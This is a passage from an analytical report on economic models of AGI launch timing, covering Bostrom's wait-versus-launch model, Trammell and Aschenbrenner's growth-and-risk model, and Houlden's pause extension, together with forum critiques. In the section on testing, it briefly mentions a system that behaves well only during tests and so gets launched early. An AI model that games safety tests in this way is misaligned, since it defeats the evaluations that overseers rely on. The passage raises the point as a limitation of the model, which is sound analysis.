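In each column, the longest waits occur at intermediate rates of safety progress. When progress is very slow, waiting reduces the risk too little to justify the deaths that occur during the delay, and when progress is very fast, the risk soon falls far enough to launch.

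The 97% limit holds only in the first row, where waiting doesn't reduce the risk. It comes from comparing launching now with never launching, and once waiting reduces the risk, never launching is no longer the best alternative. With a starting risk of 97% and safety progress of 10% a year, never launching gives 40 years of expected life and launching now gives 42, but waiting almost 16 years gives about 780. At a starting risk of 50%, launching now gives 700 years and waiting 9.4 years gives 910. (These figures are calculated from the formula for E(t).) The 97% figure is therefore a poor guide to what the timing model implies, because a planner could agree that launching is better than never launching and still refuse to launch for another decade.

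### How stable is the eight-month wait?

A starting risk of 20% is only just above the 18.6% threshold, so the eight-month wait is sensitive to the model's assumptions. The table keeps safety progress at 10% a year and varies the other assumptions. The waits in the row for a 20-year gain are calculated from Bostrom's formula, and the rest are Bostrom's own figures.

| Assumptions | Wait if risk is 20% | Wait if risk is 50% |
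|---|---|---|
| Basic model | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 3% discount rate | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| Success adds 20 years of life instead of 1,360 | 10.8 years | 19.5 years |
| 3% discount rate, life twice as good after launch | none | 6.7 years |
| The same, with diminishing value of extra life-years | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

Discounting lengthens the wait because most of the 1,400 years are far in the future. At 3% a year, 1,400 years of expected life are worth about 33 years today, and 40 years are worth about 18. The prize is then less than twice what people already have, where before it was 35 times as much. With no safety progress, the limit for launching at all would fall from 97% to 44%. (These are calculations.)

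A better quality of life after launch, by contrast, favours launching earlier, because each year of waiting is a year without it. But with a 3% discount rate and safety progress of 10% a year, the risk threshold for an immediate launch never exceeds 34%, even if life after launch is infinitely good (calculated from his formula). Unlike the utility ceiling in Jones's second model, this limit comes from the option to wait, because a better life after launch is also a stronger reason to wait until launching is safer.

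A higher discount rate shortens the wait before launch if launch improves quality of life enough, because an impatient planner wants the better life sooner. If life after launch is twice as good and the starting risk is 50%, raising the discount rate from 1.5% to 5% shortens the wait from 7.7 years to 5.7. With no improvement in quality of life, the same change lengthens the wait from 10.4 years to 12.5.

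The last row of the table adds curvature over life-years, whereas Jones applied it to consumption. Bostrom sets the curvature at γ = 0.26, a typical value from studies of how people value longer lives. He motivates the curvature with a coin flip between doubling your remaining lifespan and dying immediately, which he thinks few people would accept. A calculation with γ = 0.26 shows that a person would refuse this bet but would accept it if the chance of death were 40%. That still seems like a large appetite for risk. Raising γ to 0.35, his highest value, lengthens the wait at a starting risk of 20% from 1.1 years to 1.9.

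The constant death rate before launch may matter more than any of these. A rate of 2.5% a year gives the right remaining life expectancy, 40 years, but puts too many deaths in the early years, because most people alive today are young and will die decades from now. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or 0.8% of the world's population. The model's death rate is therefore about three times too high in the first years, when the planner has to decide whether to wait.

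Putting 0.8% into the condition for p* lowers the threshold for an immediate launch from 19% to about 6%. With a starting risk of 20%, the wait grows from eight months to about 11 years, or somewhat less because the death rate of today's population rises as it ages. With a 3% discount rate and life twice as good after launch, the correction is smaller, and the threshold falls from 25% to 16%. These results are all calculations. So even if only existing people count, the basic model makes a strong case for launching eventually but a much weaker one for launching almost at once.

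### Why pause after AGI exists?

The model so far lets the planner launch at any time and assumes that safety improves at a constant rate. Bostrom's multiphase model separates the years before anyone can build AGI from a deliberate pause between building it and deploying it widely. He expects safety to improve quickly at the start of the pause, because researchers can study the real system, test it under controlled conditions and use it to help with their work, and then more slowly as they run out of easy problems.

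In one of his eight scenarios, AGI arrives in ten years, and the risk falls by 10% a year until then. Once AGI exists, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about three and a half months, 25% for the next year, 10% for another five years and 2% after that. All eight scenarios use the 3% discount rate, the doubled quality of life and γ = 0.26. If launching today would carry a risk of 50%, the planner in this scenario pauses for a year after AGI arrives and launches at a risk of about 10%. If it would carry a risk of 99%, the pause is 1.3 years and the risk at launch about 18%. (The risks at launch are calculations.)

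Nearly half of the 56 entries in his table of results are pauses of 3.6 months or 1.3 years. These are the points at which he assumes progress drops, first to 25% a year and then to 10% or 5%. These brief pauses therefore result largely from the schedule he chose. He gives sensible reasons for expecting a burst of progress, but no evidence about its size or length.

The later slowdown also favours launching early. If AGI were available now and launching it carried an 80% risk, constant progress of 10% a year would justify a wait of 12.5 years. With the burst and the slowdown, the planner launches after 6.3 years, when progress drops to 2% a year, even though the risk is still calculated to be about 25%. The model can't show whether slow progress is a reason to stop waiting or to change how people do the research, because its planner can't affect the rate of progress.

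Bostrom also lets the planner bring AGI forward. Without that option, the planner in the ten-year scenario with a starting risk of 20% would pause for 3.6 months after AGI arrives and launch at a risk of 4.9%. A planner who could have AGI immediately would take it, pause for 1.3 years and launch at a risk of 10.5%. This brings the launch forward by nine years but more than doubles the risk (calculated from his schedule). The advice to hurry towards AGI depends on how many people would die during those nine years, and therefore on the death rate, which the model overstates.

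The death rate could also change during the pause. Bostrom thinks near-AGI systems are more likely to raise it than to lower it quickly. They could, for example, spread the ability to make biological weapons, whereas new medicines would need years of trials. If the death rate doubled once AGI existed, a 1.3-year pause in one of his scenarios would shrink to 6.6 months.

### Launching when the tests come back clean

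These planners know the risk exactly, but in a further model Bostrom makes it uncertain. When AGI first exists, the risk could be any of seven values between 1% and 99%, all equally likely. Researchers run a test each time safety work has reduced the risk by another 20%. A system with a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe fails the test 30% of the time, so the planner learns little from one result but more from a run of passes or failures. After each test, the planner updates the probabilities and decides whether to launch or keep working.

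A planner who can test the system can launch early if it keeps passing and late if it keeps failing, so testing raises expected welfare in all eight scenarios, by between 0.06% and 3.6%. Its effect on the launch's risk varies. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average wait from 1.5 years to 3.0 and lowers the average risk from 15.1% to 11.5%. In another, it shortens the wait from 6.3 years to 4.2 and raises the risk from 15.4% to 16.9%.

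Bostrom adds that tests are valuable only if the people in charge let the results change their decisions. The model also depends on dangerous systems failing tests more often than safe ones. A system that behaved well only during testing would pass as often as a safe one, and the planner would launch it early.

### Who gains from an early launch?

Remaining life expectancy averages 40 years but varies widely between people. With safety progress of 10% a year and a starting risk of 50%, a person with ten years left would want to launch after about four months, while a person with 60 years left would want to wait almost 13 years (calculated from the basic formula). People whose lives are going badly also have less to lose from a failed launch and more to gain from a successful one.

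Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worse off, which philosophers call prioritarianism, makes the best launch date earlier. Old and sick people are badly off and have little time to wait for a safer launch. People in poor countries also have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, despite being younger.

The argument depends on who counts as badly off. On what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, a person who reaches about 70 has had a full life, and further years add little. The extra weight would then go to young people, because a failed launch could deprive them of a normal lifespan, and the best launch date would be significantly later. Bostrom rejects this view. He suspects that extra years after 70 seem unappealing because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence could remove. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or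 over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in return for excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people value staying alive, but not of how much risk they would impose on younger people to do so.

### Should only existing people count?

The forum discussion focused on this premise. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objected that even people alive today want things that a count of life-years leaves out, such as happy lives for their children, a world they can understand and a world that doesn't end. He also thought the surgery analogy excluded the patient's own preferences, because a utilitarian planner decides whether to operate.

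Bostrom replied that he was working out what follows from the person-affecting view, which is one part of a more complex ethics, and that he would not endorse it all things considered. (In his 2003 paper, *Astronomical Waste*, he argued from the impersonal view that even very long delays can be worthwhile if they reduce existential risk.) He thought that concern for children, which favours waiting, and concern for parents, which favours hurrying, would roughly cancel out. He said the wish that the world not end belonged in an analysis of existential risk that he had put off and might never write. This last reply isn't convincing. The people who have that wish are alive today, so an analysis of their interests should include it unless only the length and quality of their own lives matter.

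Another commenter, habryka, compared the premise to the outlook of someone who would kill everyone else to avoid dying, and called it "deeply sociopathic". Habryka argued that earlier generations who reasoned this way would have risked humanity's survival for a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom replied that the restriction to existing people is clear from his title, and that governments come closer to serving their current citizens than to giving equal weight to everyone who might ever live. Habryka agreed that governments care less about future people, but said this is very different from not caring whether humanity dies out.

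A third commenter tested how much the premise matters by assuming that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With a starting risk of 20% and safety progress of 10% a year, the recommended wait grows from eight months to 11 years, and remaining life expectancy falls from 1,120 years to 1,008. Every recommendation in Bostrom's basic table to launch immediately becomes a delay of at least four years. The commenter called the method crude, and the 10% is an assumption, not an estimate of what people would actually sacrifice.

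A planner who gives even modest weight to humanity's survival for its own sake would wait much longer than Bostrom's planner, because life expectancy changes very little near the best launch date. In the same example, waiting five years instead of eight months would reduce life expectancy by only 2.4% but would cut the risk of extinction from 18.6% to 11.8% (calculated figures).

### Are longer lives and safer AI realistic assumptions?

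The figure of 1,400 years is arbitrary, as some commenters said, but a larger number would hardly change the timing. If success made people immortal, the calculated threshold for an immediate launch at 10% safety progress would rise only from 18.6% to 19.2%. Whether success brings radical life extension at all matters more. If it adds only 20 years, the threshold drops to 6.4%.

A better objection is that people might live much longer without superintelligence. One commenter complained that Bostrom tests this possibility but never estimates how likely it is. In one of his scenarios with a starting risk of 50%, the pause lengthens from 1.3 years to 6.3 if the death rate falls to 1/1,400 once AGI exists but before anyone deploys it. With a discount rate of 1.5% instead of 3%, the pause becomes 14.9 years. Others asked why he ignored cryonics, which freezes people after death in the hope of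 reviving them later. If it worked, people who died before the launch could still benefit from it.

Bostrom agreed that progress in cryonics or research on ageing would justify waiting longer, though he noted that few people choose cryonics and that research on ageing has been slow. He also suggested that AI short of superintelligence might speed up that research, which he saw as another reason to pause late rather than early. He warned that a major war, an engineered pandemic or a breakdown of order could happen during the wait. If humanity could become safe from both ageing and such catastrophes, he wrote, the person-affecting view would favour developing AI much more slowly.

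The commenter cousin_it suggested that AI could do something worse than kill everyone. If a few powerful people controlled it, they might keep everyone else in servitude with no means of escape. The model can't include such outcomes because it counts failure as zero further years of life. If one such outcome were as bad as success, at 1,400 years of good life, would be good, a 1% chance of it would cancel out a 1% chance of success.

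The assumed rates of safety progress matter at least as much. With a starting risk of 50%, a planner launches at once if progress is 1% a year and waits more than nine years if it is 10%. Bostrom tries a wide range of rates and calls some perhaps unrealistically extreme, but he offers no data for choosing between them. In every case, the risk declines on a schedule the planner knows in advance, regardless of how many people work on safety or how fast companies make AI more capable. One commenter placed their own estimates in the part of the tables where long pauses are best even for selfish reasons.

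### From a launch date to a policy

Bostrom summarises his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should move quickly towards AGI, then be ready to slow down while they learn what dangers remain. He says the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, because nobody controls the launch date and trying to change it could do harm.

A pause might come too early and make people less willing to accept another one when it would help. It might push development into military programmes or to less cooperative countries. If chips and algorithms kept improving during the pause, capability could make a sudden and more dangerous jump when it ended. A temporary ban might also become permanent, and in Bostrom's model existing people would then lose nearly everything they stand to gain.

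For these reasons, he is most comfortable with a pause in which the leading developer uses its lead to take extra precautions. Such a pause needs no new regulator and ends when a competitor catches up. But he puts current leads at a few months, while many of the pauses in his tables last more than a year. A pause longer than the lead would need competitors or governments to cooperate. He suggests that if American and Chinese projects were level, the two countries might agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that the main computing centres were idle.

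Kulveit expected people to overlook these qualifications and quote the surgery analogy and the harbour phrase as a general case for acceleration. Bostrom replied that this was plausible.

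## How can faster growth lower existential risk in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model?

Bostrom's planner hurries because people die during any delay. Philip Trammell, an economist at Stanford, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, study whether humanity survives in the long run. They find that faster technological growth often improves its chances, even if new technologies are dangerous.

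Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument starts from existing dangers, which Jones's model leaves out by setting extinction risk to zero in a world without AI. The real world has nuclear weapons and the means to engineer pathogens, and freezing technology would leave people exposed to both forever. At a constant annual extinction risk of 0.1%, humanity would have a 90% chance of surviving a century, a 37% chance of surviving a thousand years and about one chance in 22,000 of surviving ten thousand (this report's calculation).

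Aschenbrenner (2020) wrote the first version of the model alone. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) explains that inventors in that version choose whether to work on conventional or safety technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner dropped that choice in the 2024 version, where technology advances at a given rate and a planner decides how much consumption to give up for safety. They concluded that the tradeoff between growth and survival is "typically illusory".

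Trammell and Aschenbrenner make a more careful claim in the December 2025 version, where they look for the growth rate that minimises total risk. They say that no tradeoff exists below that rate, so one could still exist above it. The equations and calibrated numbers below come from the December 2024 version.

### Less time at each level of technology

The simplest version has no policy. The annual hazard δ depends only on the level of technology, A, which rises without limit. Some advances raise the hazard, such as learning to engineer pathogens, and others lower it, such as learning to make vaccines quickly. Because A never falls, the world passes through each level once, and the risk it runs there is the hazard at that level times the time spent there. Adding up all the levels gives the cumulative risk, X:

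X = ∫ δ(A)/Ȧ dA

where Ȧ is the speed at which technology advances. The chance that humanity survives for good is e^(−X). Faster progress raises Ȧ and so lowers X.

Suppose a stage of technology carries an annual hazard of 0.2% and lasts 100 years. The cumulative hazard is 0.2, so humanity survives the stage with a probability of e^(−0.2), or 82%. If humanity passes through the same stage in 50 years, the probability is 90%.

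The benefit of faster growth can take a long time to appear. Suppose a stage with an annual hazard of 0.1% lasts 50 years, a stage with an annual hazard of 0.5% lasts another 50, and the world is safe after that. Halving the length of the first stage raises the calculated chance of surviving both from 74% to 76%. But the chance of surviving the first 50 years falls from 95% to 86%, because the more dangerous stage starts sooner. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a 2019 forum discussion of Aschenbrenner's early work, the commenter riceissa noticed a similar pattern in Aschenbrenner's charts, which span hundreds of years. Faster growth seemed to make extinction more likely over the first 100 years, and people who worry about AI mostly have the next 20 to 100 years in mind.

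If the hazard never falls towards zero, X is infinite and catastrophe is certain at any speed of growth. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that faster growth then can't make catastrophe more likely. It can still bring catastrophe sooner. Raising a permanent hazard from 0.1% to 1% a year would cut humanity's expected future from 1,000 years to 100. They accept this and note in their January 2025 slides that concern for the short term can be a reason to slow technology down.

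A commenter on *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* suspected that the argument fails if the peak in risk is high enough, as it might be with AGI. In this simple model, a higher peak is a stronger reason to get past it quickly, because technology keeps advancing and the world has to go through the peak at some point. The objection is stronger if people can lower the peak. The commenter suggested spending more on safety while keeping growth the same, which is what most people worried about existential risk seem to be trying to do. Trammell and Aschenbrenner don't object to that, and they write that their paper is not an argument against regulating risky technologies.

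### How wealth buys safety

Spending less time at dangerous levels helps only if safer levels follow. The second mechanism, unlike the first, gives a reason to expect that they will.

A is now the most that people could consume, and the planner chooses the fraction x that they actually consume. They give up the rest for safety, either by paying for things like pandemic detection or by banning profitable but risky technologies. Consumption is C = Ax, and the annual hazard is

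δ = δ̄ A^α x^β

where δ̄ is a constant that sets the scale. If x stays the same, a 1% advance in technology raises the hazard by about α%. The other exponent, β, measures how well sacrifices buy safety, since giving up 1% of consumption lowers the hazard by about β%.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that β is greater than 1, which means that safety spending has diminishing returns, and that β is greater than α. The second condition allows growth to lower the hazard. Suppose α is 1, β is 2, and technology doubles while consumption stays the same, so that x halves. The doubling of technology multiplies the hazard by 2, and the halving of x multiplies it by a quarter, so the hazard halves overall. If β were no greater than α, putting all the gains from growth into safety would not reduce the hazard, and catastrophe would be certain unless consumption fell towards zero.

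The planner maximises ordinary discounted utility and needs no special concern for the far future. Consuming 1% more raises utility today but also raises the hazard by β%. Once it is worth making sacrifices, the planner chooses x so that the gain and the expected loss are equal:

C^(1−γ) = β δ V

where V is the discounted value of humanity's future. While people are poor, extra consumption is worth more than the safety it could buy, so the planner sets x to 1 and the hazard rises with technology. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less and they have a better future to lose. At some point the planner starts to make sacrifices, and from then on the hazard falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this rise and fall the "existential risk Kuznets curve", after a similar pattern in pollution, which rises as countries industrialise and falls once they are rich enough to clean up.

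Utility curvature decides whether the hazard falls fast enough. With γ above 1, C^(1−γ) shrinks as consumption grows, while V approaches a ceiling, so δ has to shrink as well. In the long run it falls each year by

g(β − α)(γ − 1)/(β + γ − 1)

where g is the growth rate of technology, and the cumulative risk is finite. With γ = 1, the hazard falls in proportion to 1/t, which is too slow to keep the cumulative risk finite. With γ below 1, the hazard levels off above zero. Long-term survival is therefore possible only if γ is above 1.

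Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, like Jones's, assumes that rich people have little use for more consumption. Jones's planner can only accept or refuse the growth from AI, so this assumption leads it to refuse even at low levels of risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's planner accepts the growth because it can spend much of it on safety.

### How large is the effect?

Trammell and Aschenbrenner illustrate the curve with γ = 1.5, growth and discount rates of 2%, α = 1 and β = 2. The simulation starts in 1949, when nuclear war between superpowers first became possible. Today's hazard is about 0.1% a year, a figure they take from Nicholas Stern's 2007 review of the economics of climate change. The hazard peaks about 25 years from now, at a calculated 0.18% a year, and then declines. In the simulation, humanity has a 65% chance, from today, of surviving for good. Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose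 α and β partly to make the chart easy to read, so these results are not a forecast.

The model's formulas imply that the hazard eventually falls by only 0.4% a year after its peak, so it takes more than 170 years to halve. Consumption grows at 0.8% a year, although technology would allow 2%.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner also calculate that if technology suddenly leapt ten years ahead today, the chance of survival would rise by about 0.7 percentage points, from 65% to just under 66%. The gain is small because the leap skips only ten years of a hazard slightly above 0.1% a year, so it can't remove much more than a 1% risk. A longer acceleration can do more, partly because a planner who expects faster growth has a more valuable future to protect. Once such a planner has started making sacrifices for safety, it will make larger ones even before the extra growth arrives.

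Very slow growth, by contrast, can make catastrophe certain. If technology grew only as a power of time, t^k, rather than exponentially, the hazard might fall too slowly for humanity to survive. With the parameters above, survival would require k greater than 5 (calculated from their condition), so linear progress (k = 1) would not be enough.

In the simulation, the planner spends nothing on safety until the hazard peaks. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that this is unrealistic, since real spending has risen along with the danger. They show that changing how the hazard responds to the first small amounts of safety spending fixes this without altering the long-run results. For some other hazard functions, a planner with a low enough discount rate stops consumption growth and uses further technological advances only for safety.

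### When does speed raise the risk?

So far, all the risk has been state risk. To include transition risk, as when a laboratory makes a new virus or a company builds an AI system whose effects nobody can predict, Trammell and Aschenbrenner let the hazard depend on the speed of progress as well:

δ = δ̄ A^α Ȧ^ζ x^β

Doubling the speed of progress multiplies the hazard by 2^ζ but halves the time people spend at each level of technology, so without policy it multiplies the total risk by 2^(ζ−1). At ζ = 1, speed makes no difference to the total risk, because each new technology carries the same risk whenever it arrives. Trammell and Aschenbrenner place Jones's AI model in this category. If ζ is 1.5, experiments are more dangerous when many happen at once, and doubling the speed raises the total risk by 41% (2^0.5 ≈ 1.41).

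The December 2025 version combines state risk and transition risk. In a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter, Trammell and Aschenbrenner explain that if transition risk rises more than proportionally with speed, the growth rate that minimises total risk can be finite. That rate stays above zero as long as there is any state risk.

A simplified version, worked out here, shows what this growth rate depends on. Let s be the speed of progress relative to today, a today's annual state risk and b today's annual transition risk. Ignoring policy, the total risk of crossing a stage is proportional to a/s + b·s^(ζ−1). If ζ is above 1, it is lowest when

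s = [a/((ζ − 1)b)]^(1/ζ)

The table shows the chance of getting through the earlier stage, calculated this way with ζ set to 2, a hazard of 0.2% a year and a length of 100 years at today's speed.

| Speed of progress | All state risk | 80% state, 20% transition | 20% state, 80% transition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of today's | 67% | 71% | 85% |
| Today's | 82% | 82% | 82% |
| Twice today's | 90% | 85% | 71% |
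| Four times today's | 95% | 82% | 52% |

All three worlds are equally dangerous today. In the first, people should go as fast as they can, in the second they should double their speed, and in the third they should halve it. A planner who knows only the current risk therefore can't decide whether to speed up, because that depends on how much of the risk comes from the speed itself.

2PM concludes that pausing only increases exposure, and that risk "is not eliminated by waiting. It is outrun." This holds in the first column but not in the last. The claim that the safest growth rate is always above zero rules out stopping for ever, since even a tiny hazard eventually leads to a catastrophe, but the safest rate could still be far below today's. The claim also doesn't rule out a temporary pause. At a state risk of 0.1% a year, a two-year pause lowers the chance of survival by about 0.2%, which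 could easily be justified if the pause makes a transition safer.

Policy can make faster growth safer than the table suggests. In the 2024 model, once the planner has begun imposing restrictions, a brief acceleration lowers total risk as long as ζ is below 1 + β/(γ − 1), because the planner responds to the higher hazard by tightening them. With β = 2 and γ = 1.5, the limit is 5. But this higher limit applies only after restrictions begin, which is about 25 years away in the simulation. Until then, ζ has to be below 1, as it would without any policy.

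The lenient limit also assumes that a single sacrifice reduces the risk from every experiment under way. That is plausible for monitoring wastewater for new diseases, but not for safety equipment, which each laboratory has to buy for itself. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that their model of transition risk is not a thorough study and that other plausible models would probably give different results.

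### Does the result apply to AI alone?

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simplest result assumes that all technologies speed up evenly, whereas speeding up AI alone would change the order in which technologies arrive. In an appendix, they say that developing dangerous technologies sooner, without also speeding up the ones that reduce risk, does not necessarily lower total risk.

They give an example in which faster growth is disastrous. The hazard is A times x, and x falls as 1/(1 + t)² because safety improves with the calendar, whatever happens to technology. If A grows as the square root of 1 + t, the cumulative risk is 2 and humanity has a 14% chance of surviving for good. If A grows as (1 + t)^1.5, the cumulative risk is infinite and humanity has no chance. (The two growth paths are examples calculated here from their formula.)

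AI could resemble this example if safety research takes a fixed number of years, however fast AI advances. In the 2019 discussion, riceissa also raised an argument by Wei Dai, another forum writer, that safe AGI is harder to build than unsafe AGI. If that is right, extra effort on AI could bring unsafe AGI forward by more than safe AGI.

A small increase in the risk from AI could cancel the benefit of faster growth. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, a ten-year leap in all technologies lowers cumulative risk by about 0.011. If the same leap raised the one-time risk of launching AI by more than about 1.1 percentage points, humanity's chance of survival would fall (calculated from that figure). A ten-year leap in AI alone would bring a smaller benefit to offset that risk, unless AI then sped up all other technologies. It might well do so, but only if humanity survived the launch.

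*AI acceleration*, from the newsletter Faster, please!, summarises the 2024 paper fairly, including the idea that wealth leads to more safety spending, but then concludes that slowing AI progress "may be the biggest risk of all". The paper doesn't support that conclusion, because it considers technology as a whole rather than AI specifically. *Safe Stasis Fallacy*, an online essay, agrees with Trammell and Aschenbrenner that standing still has its own dangers. But its author thinks that people who accept this, and even accept that AI would solve problems, can still disagree about whether to accelerate, stop or develop protective technologies first.

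### Will richer societies pay for safety?

The philosopher David Thorstad questions whether the danger will ever fall. According to *Summary: High risk, low reward*, an online summary of one of his papers, he considers Aschenbrenner's 2020 model the best argument that humanity is in a temporary "time of perils". But he objects that the model treats consumption as the source of risk, whereas the most worrying risks plausibly come from technology. If so, a society's willingness to limit consumption gives little reason to expect those risks to fall.

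Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply in a footnote that Thorstad was criticising an earlier draft and that the new model is robust to his objection. They are partly right. In the 2024 model, new technology raises the hazard unless people give up a larger share of what they could consume. But giving up consumption is still the only way to reduce the hazard, and it can keep up with the dangers of new technology in the long run only because they assume that β is greater than α.

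Trammell and Aschenbrenner offer some evidence that safety is currently cheap, citing Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley's estimate that spending $400 billion over a decade would reduce that decade's risk of existential catastrophe from 1.85% to 1.75% or less. That spending is about 0.06% of the world's consumption and would remove at least 5% of the risk, which implies a β of at least 87. The estimate covers only the first small sacrifices of consumption, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn that it doesn't show β to be constant. It also provides no information about α.

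A β of 87 would also imply far larger sacrifices than any government makes. With the other parameters unchanged, the planner would have started making sacrifices by 1949 and would now be giving up about 3.5% of consumption, enough to remove some 95% of the hazard (this report's calculation). That is about $2.5 trillion worldwide. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that the world spent about $100 million in 2020 specifically on reducing existential risk, which they consider far too low as a measure of all relevant sacrifices because it omits the cost of regulation. Either safety is much more expensive than Shulman and Thornley think, or real policy is far from optimal, as they believe.

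Forum critics of the 2020 version doubted its assumption that policy would be good. *Existential risk and growth deep dive 3* points out that reducing existential risk is a global public good. A country that pays for safety protects everyone, so each country has a reason to leave the cost to others. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a commenter argued that countries afraid of being conquered will spend on war and dangerous technology however rich they are. *Existential risk and growth deep dive 2*, written with input from Trammell, dismissed some common objections as weak but found others strong enough that the 2020 paper should not change readers' views much.

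Faster growth can lower risk even under some of these policy failures. If the world in the simulation consisted of ten equal countries, and each counted only the losses to its own people, each would wait until it was much richer before making sacrifices for safety. By a rough calculation, the chance of long-term survival would fall from 65% to about 10%. Faster growth would still help, because all ten countries would become more careful as they got richer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner can therefore defend their result even if current policy is bad, as long as policy eventually responds to wealth. They say that slowing technology would reduce risk only if the policy failure were severe and lasting.

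Competition could be a failure of that kind. A planner in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model always has a reason to buy more safety as they get richer, but a firm racing to build AGI may not. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model such a race in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*. Above a critical market size, firms race even though they expect success to leave them worse off. Giving each firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but it can raise or lower the chance that AGI causes a catastrophe, depending on whether the market is above or below the critical size.

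## When do the models recommend delay or gradual adoption?

A planner who controls the pace of AI development often has reason to wait, though a firm racing to build AGI may not. Waiting can help the planner in two ways. Researchers may make AI safer, or people may learn how dangerous it is and refuse it if the risk is too high. Suppose AI has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe. Safety work might cut that to 10%. A perfect test would not make the AI safer, but it would show in advance whether the AI would cause a catastrophe, so a planner who acted on the result would avoid it.

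### How long is safer AI worth waiting for?

Damon Binder proposed a rule in 2021 for a planner who cares only about whether humanity survives to launch a safe superintelligence. Until the launch, humanity faces a background hazard of h a year from other dangers, such as nuclear war. If a launch after t years carries a one-time risk p(t), the chance of success is e^(−ht) × (1 − p(t)). The planner should wait as long as each year's safety work raises the chance of a safe launch by a larger percentage than the background hazard lowers the chance of surviving until launch. Gan credits the condition behind this rule to both Binder and Bostrom.

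With a launch risk of 20% and safety progress of 10% a year, one year of work cuts the risk to 18%. The chance of a safe launch rises from 80% to 82%, a gain of 2.5%. If the background hazard is 0.1% a year, waiting is clearly worthwhile. The gain shrinks as the launch gets safer, and the planner stops waiting when the risk reaches

p* = h/(h + r)

where r is the continuous rate of safety progress. Here p* is 0.9%, and a planner who starts at 20% waits 29 years (calculated from the formula).

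This is Bostrom's formula with h replacing the death rate before launch and a death rate of zero afterward. In the same situation, Bostrom's planner waits eight months and launches at 18.6%. The two planners make the same assumptions about AI and safety research, but Bostrom's counts the 2.5% of people who die each year in his model, while the other counts only a 0.1% chance that everyone dies.

The rule also shows how a safety technique could backfire. A government that puts its own chance of destruction at 1% a year would launch at a risk of 8.7%. If someone published a method that cut the risk of launching from 12% to 6%, that government would go ahead, although the threshold for humanity as a whole is still 0.9%. (These are calculations with the same rate of safety progress.)

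Binder's case for delay depends on safety progress. Without it, r is zero and p* is 100%, so the planner launches immediately unless extinction is certain.

### Adding a pause to Jones's model

Houlden (2024), in *An Extension for EAs and a Summary for Non-economists* (EAs are effective altruists), makes two changes to Jones's first model, in which the planner can switch AI off. Consumption now grows at 2% a year whenever AI is off, and risk and growth build up over time instead of arriving all at once.

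AI now has to beat ordinary growth. With AI growth of 10%, an annual hazard of 1% and γ = 1.01, the planner uses AI for 15 years instead of 37. (Jones's figure was 40 years because he used exactly logarithmic utility.) Working through Houlden's assumptions gives a rule for when to use AI:

(g − g₀) × ε > δ

where g and g₀ are again growth with and without AI, and ε is the percentage by which the value of the future rises when consumption rises by 1%. With γ = 2 and a discount rate of 2%, ε is 1/13, so the planner refuses any hazard above 8%/13, or 0.62% a year. In Jones's version the threshold was 1.67%. A planner who would have used AI for four and a half years at a hazard of 1% now never switches it on. If AI growth is 30%, the threshold is 2.2%, and ordinary growth matters much less. (These thresholds are calculations.)

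Houlden's second change is a pause of P years before AI starts, during which the annual hazard falls to δ_P = δ₀e^(−θP). In his main example, AI growth is 30%, δ₀ is 1%, and θ is 10% or 20% a year. The planner chooses the length of the pause, P, and the years of AI use after it, T, to maximise

W = ∫₀^P e^(−ρt) u(e^(g₀t)) dt + e^(−ρP) × [∫₀^T e^(−(ρ+δ_P)s) u(c_P e^(gs)) ds + e^(−(ρ+δ_P)T) V(c_P e^(gT))]

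The first integral is welfare during the pause. The second is welfare while AI is running, discounted for the risk of extinction as well as for time. The last term is the value V of the future after the planner switches AI off. Consumption is 1 today and c_P at the end of the pause.

Houlden originally found that pauses were worthwhile only when γ was close to 1. A five-year pause would lower the hazard to 0.6%, and a 13-year pause, which the planner chooses at a lower discount rate, would lower it to 0.27%. He found no reason to pause when γ was 2 or 3.

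In August 2025 Houlden added a correction. His code had settled on local optima, meaning choices better than those nearby but not the best overall. New code found non-zero pauses for two values of γ, evidently 2 and 3, since the old results already included pauses for γ near 1. He left the old table in place, and the note at the top of his post gives no new lengths. The lengths below are recalculated from the assumptions he describes, with θ at 10% a year, and are not output from his code:

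| γ | Discount rate | Best pause | AI use after the pause | AI use without a pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2% | 14 years | 6 years | 2.4 years |
| 3 | 2% | 15 years | 2.1 years | 0.6 years |
| 2 | 5% | 2.5 years | 4.3 years | 3.6 years |
| 3 | 5% | under 6 months | 1.5 years | 1.5 years |

The correction reverses one of Houlden's conclusions. He had written that a pause is justified only if returns to consumption diminish weakly or the discount rate is low, and that the discount rate mattered only when γ was low. But strongly diminishing returns also reduce the loss from a pause. With γ = 2 and a discount rate of 2%, using AI immediately makes the future only 1.2% better than never using it, so postponing that gain sacrifices very little. The low value of extra wealth leads Jones's planner to refuse AI at small risks, and it also makes Houlden's planner willing to wait.

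He also studied a fixed six-month pause that cuts the hazard by 5% or 10%. He found that it could raise welfare by up to 3.27% when γ was near 1 but always lowered welfare at higher γ. But in the recalculation, with γ = 2 and a 2% discount rate, even the pause that cuts the hazard by 5% is slightly better than no pause. The correction doesn't cover his pause results, but they probably need checking too.

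Houlden concedes that a pause alone is unlikely to make AI safer and would have to come with investment in safety. If the hazard did not fall during the pause, the planner in his model would start using AI at once.

### Adopting AI slowly while learning about the danger

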